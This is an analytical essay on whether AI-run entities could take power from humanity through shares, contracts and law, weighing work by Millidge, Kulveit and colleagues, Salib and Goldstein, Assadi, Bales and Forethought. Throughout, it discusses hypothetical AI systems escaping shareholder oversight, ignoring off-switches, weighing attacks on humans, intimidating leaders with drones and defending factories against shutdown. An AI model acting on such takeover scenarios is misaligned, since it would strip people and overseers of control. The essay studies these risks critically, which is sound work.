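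The Congressional Research Service reports that the US competition authorities asked in March 2026 whether merger notices should cover deals that combine a licence with hiring. Covering those deals would close the gap shown by the Groq deal, but not the gap left when a board lets an AI run the company. A rule modelled on Schedule 13D could require listed companies to announce within five business days that an AI system had taken over decisions above a certain size. Shareholders would at least learn of the change while it was still easy to reverse.

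## Whether human shareholders would stay in charge

People own nearly all the world's shares, land and machines, directly or through funds and governments. If they kept these assets while AI took over the work, they could live on profits and rents, and they would still elect the boards of companies run by AI.

Such an economy could go wrong in two ways. A few families might end up with nearly all the shares, leaving most people with less wealth and influence. Or AI-run entities might end up making the decisions, with no group of people able to overrule them. Humanity as a whole would lose control only in the second case, because in the first the families would still be in charge.

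### The case for owners

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expect that people will still own capital after full automation, but that fewer and fewer people will hold it. They start from Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past because capital needed workers. Extra hammers are worth little without more people to use them, and workers become more valuable when hammers are plentiful. Robots that could do the workers' jobs would remove this limit on inequality.

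*Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Economic Forces, 2026), a critical reply to the essay, describes it as claiming that labour's share of income will fall to zero and that a global progressive tax on capital will then be almost the only way to prevent extreme inequality. Patel's own summary is that the heirs of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors will probably control all the galaxies.

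Saving alone takes generations to produce inequality of this kind. Suppose two families start with equal fortunes and earn the same return, but one spends 2 per cent of its wealth each year and the other 5 per cent. The thriftier family is only 6 per cent richer after two years, and about 4.5 times as rich after 50.

The prediction about galaxies assumes that today's property rights survive. *On owning galaxies*, an online essay, attributes that assumption to a lack of imagination. A commenter on the essay argues that the survival of property rights is one possible outcome, since AI might keep following its developer's specification in the spirit the company intended.

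Even then, shareholders might not be in charge. They can vote for directors but can't directly instruct an AI model, as the executives and engineers who write its specification can. Given several years, shareholders could replace the board and have the specification rewritten, but they might never get the chance if AI gained most of its power between two annual meetings. Control would then have passed from many people to a few, unless the AI had also stopped following the specification.

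### How owners could fall behind

Beren Millidge expects newcomers to dilute the original owners' share of a fast-growing economy and gives reasons why those owners would struggle to prevent it.

Today's owners could fall behind because capital changes form. Before the Industrial Revolution, it consisted mostly of farmland. Factories and railways then earned much higher returns, and industrialists who started with little overtook the landowners. Millidge expects AI to create new kinds of capital in the same way, such as computing power and AI systems themselves. People who own most of today's assets might not own most of the new ones, and the cost of switching could hold them back.

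Investors could reprice existing capital within days, even though the new capital would take years to build. The gains would go to whoever held shares in AI companies at the time, and in 2026 those shareholders were people. Humanity as a whole would lose out only if AI-run entities with no human owners held much of the new capital.

Millidge argues that human shareholders can't fully protect themselves by buying index funds, because nobody can truly index the whole economy. Most growth in a technological revolution comes from new companies, while standard index funds hold established ones. Some new companies also need so little outside money that investors never get a large stake. An early industrialist, for example, might borrow enough to build one factory and pay for the rest out of its profits. Trammell makes a related point in Forethought's interview *Will automation cause runaway inequality*,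 which covers how privately held companies are already concentrating wealth.

Anthropic's history supports this only in part. The company was worth more than $1.4 trillion at its November 2026 offering price, so anyone who had waited for the shares to reach the stock market had missed most of the growth. But index funds already owned some of it through Amazon, an early investor. Anthropic also had to sell shares to outsiders because it needed enormous sums for computing. An AI-run company that needed chips and power stations would face the same pressure. One that brokered deals by email, as Critch's DAOs do, could grow without selling shares, but it would start so small that it would need extraordinary growth to matter within two years.

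Millidge also argues that owners cannot capture all the value that others create with their capital. Suppose the owner of a data centre rents identical machines to three AI agents, and a day's use is worth $100 to the first, $70 to the second and $50 to the third. If the owner must charge one price, the most profitable is $50, which brings in $150. The agents keep $70 of the $220 they produce. To capture everything, the owner would have to know what a day's use is worth to each agent and charge that amount. This is especially hard in a new industry, because nobody knows in advance which uses will be profitable.

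The $70 adds to AI wealth only if the agents can keep it. If each agent works for a human-owned company, the money goes to that company's shareholders, and one group of people gains at another's expense. The argument therefore depends on entities without owners, or on AIs legally owning property, and neither has a secure legal basis. Millidge concedes that companies have little direct commercial reason to build AI that pursues its own long-term goals. Even with a legal route, Millidge expects the shift to take at least decades.

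Investors' weakness against managers could matter much sooner. According to Millidge, managers know a company from the inside and care about it intensely, whereas an investor who owns a little of 3,000 companies has little reason to study any of them. In practice, shareholders mostly prevent only the worst abuses. AI managers who worked faster than humans and coordinated easily with one another would increase managers' advantage, and people's loss of control could become irreversible while they still owned nearly everything. This could happen within a year or two, because boards would only have to delegate and then stop checking, as they do in Critch's slow stories.

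### The landed aristocracy

Millidge draws much of this from the history of European landowners. Before industrialisation they held most of the capital and controlled politics, so they were well placed to make the huge investments that new industries needed. They still lost their dominance, often without a revolution. Landowners could predict what a field would yield, so they could charge farm tenants nearly everything they produced beyond subsistence. But they didn't know what a factory on the same field might earn, so its builder could rent the land cheaply and keep most of the profit.

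The comparison with aristocrats is a useful warning that owning everything at the start may not be enough to stay in charge. It is weaker evidence that humanity would lose control to AI. The aristocrats lost to other people, who could already own property and sign contracts, whereas AI systems cannot yet do either in their own name.

Owners of capital may also get better terms from AI-run businesses than landowners got from industrialists. Millidge explains that few people knew how to build an industrial business, while there were many landowners to rent from, so the industrialists got the better terms. But an AI system that can run a business can be copied, and thousands of copies might compete for a limited supply of chips and electricity. Most of the gain would then go to whoever owned the chips. Landowners did well in the industrial age when they held something scarce. The Grosvenor family,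 for example, still owns large parts of central London.

Diversifying is also far easier now than it was in 1800, when a landowner had few listed industrial companies to invest in. British landowners also lost power slowly. They dominated the House of Lords, which could veto most laws until 1911, well over a century after the first cotton mills. Their failure to adapt over generations is a poor guide to a transition that takes 18 months, which might leave existing owners no time to adapt but also leave a new class of owners little time to grow rich.

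### An economy that no longer needs workers

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that the economy serves people mainly because it depends on them. For over a century, about 60 per cent of US national income has gone to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. People can reliably buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and customers have wages to spend. Workers can also strike, and consumers can boycott a company. If AI did the work, people would lose their wages and these ways of influencing companies.

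Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more severe outcome. In relative disempowerment, people remain well off, perhaps through shares or government payments, but AI systems make more and more of the decisions and control more of the resources. Output grows quickly, but much of it goes to computing projects that mean nothing to people. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and some people can no longer afford necessities even though the economy is richer than ever.

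If labour's share of income fell from 60 per cent to zero and people still owned all the capital, all the income would still go to people. Shareholders would decide what to buy, and everyone else would depend on them or on the state. Humanity as a whole would lose out only if AI systems also kept income for themselves or spent their owners' money as they saw fit. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to happen partly because companies that insist on close human oversight fall behind their competitors, as in Critch's slow stories.

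The argument about wages depends on companies no longer needing human workers, which would take longer than the flash economy allows. Companies need miners, electricians and lorry drivers until somebody has built the machines to replace them. If ownership changed hands within a year while physical production lagged, most workers would still be necessary, and people who had lost their shares could still hurt the new owners with a general strike. Pressure to delegate decisions could take effect sooner, within months in companies that run mainly on software.

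### Votes, funds and kill switches

If wages disappeared, governments could send people money. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares this with plans that would also give people some control over the capital. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI and robots that can do practically all human work.

| Plan | What people receive | Control over companies |
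|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | Regular cash | Only through elections, taxes and laws |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Income from a fund that the state owns | The state votes as a shareholder |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own | Each citizen votes, if the shares carry votes |
| Universal capital with kill switches | Particular machines, with a device to stop them | Each owner can shut equipment down |

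A basic income might not last, because it depends on politicians and companies continuing to support people whose labour they no longer need. Democracy and the welfare state grew after the Industrial Revolution partly because elites needed educated workers, who lived close together in cities and could strike. Shares give their owners an additional source of income and influence. If a company moves abroad, the state may lose the power to tax it, but a fund or citizen with shares still receives dividends and can still vote.

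Trammell and Ho also give a reason for optimism. Rich countries already support many people whose labour the market values little, including disabled people and especially the elderly. Each wealthy taxpayer goes along with this partly because the others fund a legal system that punishes cheats. Such an arrangement could continue indefinitely, though a political shock could upset it.

Voting shares might still give citizens little control if the shares were spread very widely. If a government gave 250 million adults equal parts of 40 per cent of a company, each would have one vote in 625 million and almost no reason to read the accounts. Most would probably follow a voting adviser, which might itself be an AI. A sovereign fund could vote the whole 40 per cent together, and Trammell and Ho accept that a democratic fund might therefore give citizens more influence than shares of their own. However,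 the fund's officials could also delegate their voting decisions.

Kill switches avoid this problem because they don't rely on a board obeying a vote. They would give citizens the same kind of power as the guard at the factory gate, letting them withdraw machines as workers now withdraw labour. Trammell and Ho use the idea as an extreme case and warn that devices able to destroy vital equipment could be immensely dangerous.

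Only part of these plans could be in place within a year or two. Britain nationalised Northern Rock in under a week, so a determined government could move shares into a fund quickly. Fitting switches to millions of machines is physical work that would take far longer. The fund would also have to own the right companies. If it held today's largest firms and the growth went to new AI-run ones, it would have Millidge's indexing problem.

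### Property rights for AI and the gains from trade

A different approach is to give AI systems something to lose. In a law review article, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose letting them own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them. The article concerns capable AI systems whose goals differ from people's.

Without such rights, each side has reason to fear the other, because people may switch the AI off and the AI may try to seize their resources first. Salib and Goldstein represent this with illustrative scores.

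| | Humans attack | Humans leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Attacking scores higher whatever the other side does, so both sides attack and get 1,000 points each. A peace treaty wouldn't prevent this, because no court would be left to enforce it if one side destroyed the other. Courts can enforce small deals, however. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, then make a similar deal the next day. If each deal is worth 3 points to each side, 1,667 deals are worth 5,001, slightly more than a successful attack.

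The sum leaves out the chance that trade will end. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting future deals would generally just mean that more deals were needed. But if each deal counts for a fraction d of the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3/(1 − d), which exceeds 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. With these scores, an AI that saw more than a 0.06 per cent chance of trade ending after each deal would do better to attack. The scores are invented, so the exact threshold has no special meaning, but the example shows that peace depends on both sides expecting trade to last.

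People must also have something to sell. At first they have computers, land and labour. Salib and Goldstein argue that human labour could stay valuable even if AI became better at every task, because of comparative advantage. Suppose a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour. She still gains by paying an accountant $300, because her half hour is worth $500. An AI short of chips might likewise hire people to maintain its servers, since people can live and work without chips.

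If the AI is short of energy instead, it and the people it might employ need the same thing. Salib and Goldstein accept that it would then have reason to take the power supply and let people starve. They also accept that the argument fails for an AI so powerful that it would lose almost nothing by attacking and gain nothing from trade. To keep AI from reaching that point, they would attach duties to the rights, including bans on buying weapons or political influence and on improving itself without human oversight. They also oppose any right for AI systems to copy themselves freely, since Hoel and Aguirre's machine corporations would evade regulators by doing so.

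A bargain that keeps the peace may still leave people with little. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a war between people and an AI that would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and that each side is equally likely to win. Each side can expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both prefer a settlement that gives them more. If the AI had a 95 per cent chance of winning, it could expect 76 per cent from war and people only 4 per cent. Any settlement that left people with between 4 and 24 per cent would then be better for both sides than war.

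A reader of *AI rights for human safety*, an online post about the proposal, asked whether capable AI systems with property rights would soon own everything. The authors replied that much depends on whether people keep an advantage in producing something. They noted that manufacturing shrank as a share of the economy in the twentieth century as factories became more productive. Work that only people could do might similarly take up a growing share as AI made everything else cheap.

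Gains from trade would be greatest early in a flash economy, while AI-run entities still needed people to build and repair things. The argument therefore holds for the first year or two, provided AI systems expect the trade to continue, and weakens as robots take over that work. The law would change more slowly than the economy. Salib and Goldstein themselves call legal change slow and laborious, and several American states have instead denied AI legal personhood.

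### Whether AI would need secure property

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi defends a similar proposal without assuming that people have any work to offer. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI labs. He argues that people could live entirely on rents and dividends, and that AI systems would leave human property alone because seizing it would make all property less secure, including their own.

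Assadi compares this with Alaska, where non-federal property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the constitution, take it all and easily win any war that followed. They don't, mainly because everyone else would wonder who was next and stop working and investing. According to the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent after the Bolsheviks seized most Russian land and industry. A civil war was under way, so the seizures explain only part of the collapse.

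Assadi also expects property rights to make AI safer to build. If AI systems could demand wages, a company could recover its training costs only by building systems that chose to hand over their earnings, which would give it a direct financial reason to solve alignment. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Assadi, replied that a company able to do this could presumably make its AI obey in other ways, so the property rights would add little. Assadi answered that later systems might drift from the first ones' values, and that if alignment proved hard, companies would have less reason to build such systems.

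Filan mainly objected that AI systems could distinguish between those who produce something and those who don't. They could then take property from people, who would produce nothing, and still trust one another. Assadi replied that AI systems that are useful today will one day be obsolete, so they would not want a rule that let others seize the savings of anyone obsolete. Weaker AI systems might refuse to work for the same wages if stronger ones began taking property. Filan countered that the stronger systems could replace the weaker ones with copies of themselves.

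Russia's break-up of Yukos and Germany's seizure of a Gazprom subsidiary support Filan's argument. Neither country's economy collapsed, because other owners could see why the state had singled out those companies. The United States drove the Cherokees from their land in the 1830s, yet settlers' land titles stayed secure. Assadi argues that the expulsion was irrational because it taught other tribes not to trust American promises. The tribes did lose trust, but the settlers still kept the land.

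Support for the elderly is a better precedent for Assadi's argument, since workers pay for people who no longer produce anything. But workers expect to grow old themselves, and old people can vote. Whether an AI would see an idle human as its own future depends on whether it expects to become obsolete and whether it would care. People with no labour to offer and no force to use might also lose out without any theft. AI systems could keep the old rules for existing property and do most of their business under new ones that people couldn't understand or use. Assadi answers that a beach ice cream seller doesn't understand Amazon's systems either, and Amazon leaves the seller alone. But idle shareholders might not have the customers and police protection that the seller still has.

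Assadi's argument works best for a transition that takes decades, in which many kinds of AI gradually become part of companies that also employ people. Assadi accepts that it would not apply to a single AI that quickly became powerful enough to need nobody else. It might apply to the DAOs in the flash economy for a while, because a DAO that had acquired real estate companies through ordinary share purchases would want courts to go on enforcing share ownership, at least until it could defend its factories itself.

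Even if the argument is right, Assadi's rule would protect people's wealth better than their control. Assadi expects AI systems to end up with most property, whether or not they have legal rights, because they will earn more than people and invest their earnings. People could then be rich and safe but permanently outvoted by AI shareholders. If a parliament tried to reverse this by cancelling AI-owned shares, it would commit the kind of seizure the rule is meant to deter. AI systems would then have a reason to resist, the same one that is supposed to keep them from robbing people.

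## Whether finance and law are the main route to disempowerment

The strong thesis is that humanity loses power mainly through finance and law. Supporting it requires showing that AIs control many assets and that finance or law, rather than hunger or fear, would make people unable or unwilling to take them back.

### What counts as losing power

*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024), a philosophy paper, distinguishes two kinds of power. Power-to is the capacity to do a wide range of things, and money provides it. Power-over is the ability to make others do what they otherwise would not. One party can gain power-to without anyone else losing it. For example, a researcher who gets rich by curing cancer also enables patients to do more. So if AI systems became rich, that alone would not show that people had lost power.

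A share gives its owner a claim on a company's profits and some control over the company. Control rights matter more for disempowerment than wealth does, because everyone's claims on profits can grow at once if the economy grows, but only one side can hold a majority of a company's votes.

Bales describes three ways people could lose power to AI, and all three occur in Critch's story. Domination means AI systems have illegitimate power over people, as when armed drones visit heads of state. Incapacitation means people can no longer build good lives, which happens only at the end, when farmland, water and oxygen run out. Until then, free homes and food make most people's lives easier. Disenfranchisement means humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

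Disempowerment here is closest to disenfranchisement, with the added condition that people cannot regain their influence. Disempowered people could still live comfortably. Bales imagines humanity keeping most of the Earth's resources while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy, and leaves it partly open whether that counts as disempowerment.

The DAOs' reasons for controlling people also change during the story. Bales uses the term "Goldilocks zone" for the range of abilities in which an AI is strong enough to control people but still wants their labour or fears their resistance. A DAO that hires 100,000 carpenters is plausibly in that zone. By year two the DAOs no longer need anyone. Factories use up what people need to live, so people die without any DAO having to give them orders.

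### From a register entry to a running factory

An entry in a share register gives a DAO control of a factory only if other people act on it. Similarly, the interviewer Daniel Filan remarks in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025) that a general who declares a coup and then does nothing more has not taken over a country.

| Step | Who could refuse | What automation changes |
|---|---|---|
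| The register names the DAO as owner | The registrar | A smart contract records the transfer |
| The DAO votes in new directors | The old board, by disputing the vote | A program counts the votes and carries out the result |
| The directors install a new manager | The old manager, by keeping passwords and keys | Whoever holds the master key decides who manages |
| Workers and machines follow the manager | Workers, by striking or stalling | Robots follow whoever controls their software |
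| A court orders anyone who resists to leave | The judge | An AI system drafts or makes the ruling |
| Police enforce the order | Individual officers, or the whole force | Drones replace the officers |

An executive who refuses to leave can obstruct a company's owners for years. In 2020 the board of Arm China, a joint venture between the British chip designer Arm and the investment firm Hopu, tried to remove its chief executive, Allen Wu. Ye (2022) reports that Wu refused to leave and kept control, which made it harder for Arm to audit the business before a planned stock market listing. According to PC Gamer's *Arm China finally boots rogue CEO that's held it hostage*, Wu had the company's seal, or chop, which serves as its signature.

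The deadlock ended in April 2022. According to Arm (2022), the board voted unanimously to resolve the dispute, and the Shenzhen authorities registered one of two new chief executives as the company's legal representative. The South China Morning Post reports that Shenzhen also issued a new licence and a new chop.

For nearly two years, majority owners could not run their company. But Wu's control of it was also largely legal, since a seal is useful only while banks and officials accept it. A dismissed AI manager that also ran the machines would be harder to remove, because a new registration would not give anyone else control of them.

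Refusal matters most among soldiers and police. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) says that people's reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders has been a crucial check on power throughout history. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* notes that officials can also delay an order without openly refusing it. Kulveit and colleagues add that a government cannot do too much harm to the population it recruits its security forces from, because those forces could overthrow it or let others do so.

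AI could remove these checks by replacing the people who provide them. Davidson gives the example of Ghana, where whoever seized power still needed the rest of society to cooperate for the country to function well. Sufficiently capable AI might make that cooperation unnecessary. It would not have to replace every soldier. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when those battalions could keep other forces from intervening.

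However, automation does not necessarily strengthen legal owners. If a factory's robots obeyed only its registered owners, legal title would be more powerful than it is today, because no worker could defy it, but it would give owners very little control if the robots ignored the share register. Developers could also train AI systems to refuse some orders, including their owners'. Claude Fable 5.2 has already refused to enter a false date of birth for a business it was running, though refusing to help with a coup would be a far harder test.

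### If the DAOs could not hold money or make contracts

In the early months, a DAO's main physical need is computing power, which it gets through deals with companies. If the law forbade those deals, companies could not sue a DAO for payment and might commit an offence by serving it. But the DAO could still find a person to sign and pay on its behalf, persuade companies to follow its advice, or steal what it needed.

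One willing person with an LLC could rent computers for a DAO and later hire a mining company. With only a few dozen DAOs in the first two months, a few dozen such people would be enough. The ban would mainly make each DAO rely on an accomplice who might change sides or go to the police. A DAO could still hold GasCoin, because a program that has the key to a digital wallet can spend the coins whatever the law says.

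Force would be a poor substitute for trade at this stage. Bales points out that people would probably retaliate against an AI system that attacked them, using whatever AI systems they still controlled. In a world with many AI powers, they could also ally with some against others. A DAO without factories would therefore take an enormous risk by attacking. A company that signs a contract with it has no reason to fight, so the right to make contracts is most valuable to DAOs when they are weakest.

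Critch's slow stories also reach human extinction without AI-run entities owning anything in their own names. He changes the banking details between versions but keeps the same ending. Because he chose that ending, it isn't evidence about the world. But anyone who finds the slow versions believable has to accept that an AI can gain control of mines and factories by managing them for human owners.

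A ban on AI ownership would therefore probably delay the flash economy, perhaps considerably, but other routes to the same outcome would remain.

### If they owned everything but had built nothing

Suppose instead that the DAOs had contracts with almost every major company and controlled the large landlords, but there were no new mines, farms or robots. A government could cancel the DAOs' shares and contracts, or suspend their voting rights, as Germany did with the shareholders of a Gazprom subsidiary. People would still be running the plants, so production could continue. Companies that a DAO had introduced to each other could keep trading without paying the DAO its cut.

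The losses would depend on how the government took control away from an AI-run entity. Suppose a DAO had bought control of the ten largest REITs for $401 billion, four-fifths of it borrowed. If the government cancelled the shares and ignored the loans, lenders, perhaps including pension funds, could lose about $321 billion. If it took over both the shares and the loans, the lenders could still be repaid, and the main loss would be the DAO's own $80 billion.

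Companies could depend on the DAOs even though nothing new had been built. If a DAO's software had planned a supermarket's deliveries for five months, the supermarket would probably still employ people who knew how to plan them. After five years it might not, and cancelling the contract would then be legally easy but could leave shelves empty. This dependence comes from delegation, and it takes time to develop because people have to leave or forget their skills.

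Governments might also hesitate for fear of losing business to other countries. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes one slow scenario in which some countries relax their rules to attract automated companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then relax their own rules or lose importance. A country that cancelled the DAOs' claims could lose business in the same way, at least for a while. This risk is a reason to avoid acting alone, but governments could still act.

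### If people owned every DAO

Even if each DAO had a human owner who could collect its profits and switch it off, competition would push the owners to let their DAOs expand. In year two, with factories multiplying fivefold each day, an owner who paused expansion for three days would fall behind an equal rival by a factor of 5³, or 125.

The owners would also have a strong reason to stop, since they need water and oxygen too. If the story's three factory-building DAOs can agree to divide the planet, three human owners could presumably agree to keep it habitable.

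That agreement could still leave three people in charge of the world. Forethought warns that even a perfectly aligned AI would be catastrophic if it was loyal to someone staging a coup. Nearly everyone would lose power, even though humans would still hold it.

All of this assumes that the off-switches work. If the DAOs ignored their owners, legal ownership would make no difference and the story could end as Critch wrote it. Forethought describes a similar danger for coup leaders, who might lose power to the AI systems they relied on if those systems turned out to have other goals.

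### News, gifts, dependence and force

Contracts and shares are only some of the means by which the DAOs gain power.

| Route | When it matters | What it does for the DAOs | What people would need to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective news | From day 90 | Makes companies readier to deal and the public less worried | Other trusted sources, and time |
| Gifts and free goods | Months 6–12 | Reduce support for regulation | Willingness to give up the benefits |
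| Dependence | From late in year one | Makes a shutdown dangerous | Replacement supplies of food and other necessities |
| Armed drones | Start of year two | Intimidate the leaders of nuclear-armed countries | A stronger armed force |
| Well-defended factories | Year two | Prevent people from shutting production down | A stronger armed force, before the factories multiply |

Almost everyone reads news that favours the DAOs, and it persuades people partly because life really is improving. Some religious leaders call the new economy a miracle. Real companies have also used money to shape opinion. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, which influenced government policy and public attitudes for decades. But many governments eventually restricted smoking anyway, so the example shows that persuasion can delay government action, not that it can make a change permanent.

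States that live on oil revenue are a closer precedent for the gifts. Kulveit and colleagues explain that their governments can keep the loyalty of elites and the army by distributing wealth, and that citizens who pay little tax tend to take less part in politics. Critch's DAOs use gifts of cars, yachts and houses in much the same way. The DAOs need money or factories to provide these gifts, so this route relies on the contracts and trading profits that came earlier.

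Dependence would probably take longer than Critch suggests. If construction rose steadily from 10,000 to 100,000 houses a day over six months, the DAOs would finish about ten million houses by the end of the first year. At four people to a house, that would house 40 million people, or about 0.5 per cent of the world's population. The residents could also keep living in their solar-powered homes if the DAOs shut down. Food is a more serious problem, because people need it every day, but most farmers would still have their land and machinery after a few months of competition from free food.

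Force is the most direct way to stop people from taking control back. Critch doesn't explain where the drones come from, but the DAOs presumably build them in factories they obtained through contracts. Fast-growing factories would then supply both weapons and defences.

The story's point of no return comes in year two. By the time people are certain of the danger, the DAOs' facilities are "so pervasive, well-defended, and intertwined with our basic needs" that nobody can stop them. This passage describes force and dependence without mentioning shares or contracts. In one of the slow versions, governments find they could shut down the automated companies only by fighting a civil war against them and the people who depend on them to survive.

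Finance and law come first in the flash economy, where the DAOs start with a currency and brokered deals. The contracts give the DAOs the means to build factories before any organised opposition forms. But at day 150 people could still cancel the contracts and keep the plants running, so finance and law are not what finally makes disempowerment irreversible. They may not be necessary either, since the slow stories suggest that the same ending could happen without them.

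Kulveit and colleagues would probably object to ranking the routes, because they expect economic, cultural and political power to reinforce one another. A company can use its profits to influence policy, then use the new policy to earn more. A remedy can also move the problem elsewhere. If the state distributed AI profits to citizens who no longer earned wages, for instance, it would gain economic leverage over them. These interactions are a good reason not to rely on company law alone, but it is still useful to know which changes people could reverse at a given time.

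### The strong thesis, premise by premise

The strong thesis depends on five premises.

1. AI-run entities gain control of a large part of the economy within a year or two. They would struggle to buy that much, because they would need enormous sums and willing sellers, and some purchases would require official approval. Its defenders can answer that boards could delegate management to AI without selling a share. Boards can also take that power back, however, so the answer makes the premise more plausible only by making the transfer less secure.

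2. People and machines act on the legal record. Arm China shows that they sometimes don't, even after a valid decision by the board. But the authorities did eventually enforce the owners' choice, and most changes of management need no enforcement at all. The premise is sound for ordinary companies today. It would be less secure for a factory whose software could ignore the register.

3. AI-run entities use their control in ways that take power from people. Bales argues that this is much more likely if they have broadly scoped goals, which cover long periods and large scales. A system that only advises on a share trade within the next minute has little reason to shape civilisation. Critch's DAOs roughly maximise production and exchange, apparently without limit, so they fit the dangerous case. Bales also allows that many systems with modest goals might together crowd people out, but does not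 analyse that possibility. He considers the existing arguments for such extreme ambitions and abilities speculative.

4. People do not use the law to take control back. Governments have frozen and seized assets many times, so it would be strange if they never tried. They might still fail to act in time if voters liked the free goods, lenders feared losses, and each country worried that the DAOs would move to another. None of these obstacles is permanent, but in a fast story a delay of several months could be enough.

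5. Finance or law is what stops them. This is the weakest premise. If a parliament did nothing because it feared drones or a food shortage, force or dependence would be the cause. If it did nothing because voters believed the DAOs were wonderful, the cause would be persuasion. And if people understood the danger, were able to reverse the transfer, and simply preferred to respect property rights, they would not have lost the ability to decide.

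The best defence of the fifth premise is that law coordinates people. According to Forethought, coups are rare in mature democracies partly because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect others to do the same. That expectation could also protect AI-run entities. If courts had upheld a DAO's title to a power station, a police officer who wanted to seize it could not be sure that any colleague would help. Everyone might want to take the power station back but wait for someone else to act first. Humanity could then lose control through law without any threat of force.

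But a parliament could end the waiting by passing a new law, because every officer would then know what the others were likely to do. To prevent this, AI-run entities would need some lasting control over legislation, such as a constitutional rule protecting their property and enough political influence to block amendments. They would be unlikely to gain both within a year or two.

The slow pace of physical production makes the fifth premise even harder to defend. The strong thesis is most distinctive in the period after ownership has moved but before production has caught up. During that period, workers and police could still refuse to serve the new owners, even if every court upheld the contracts.
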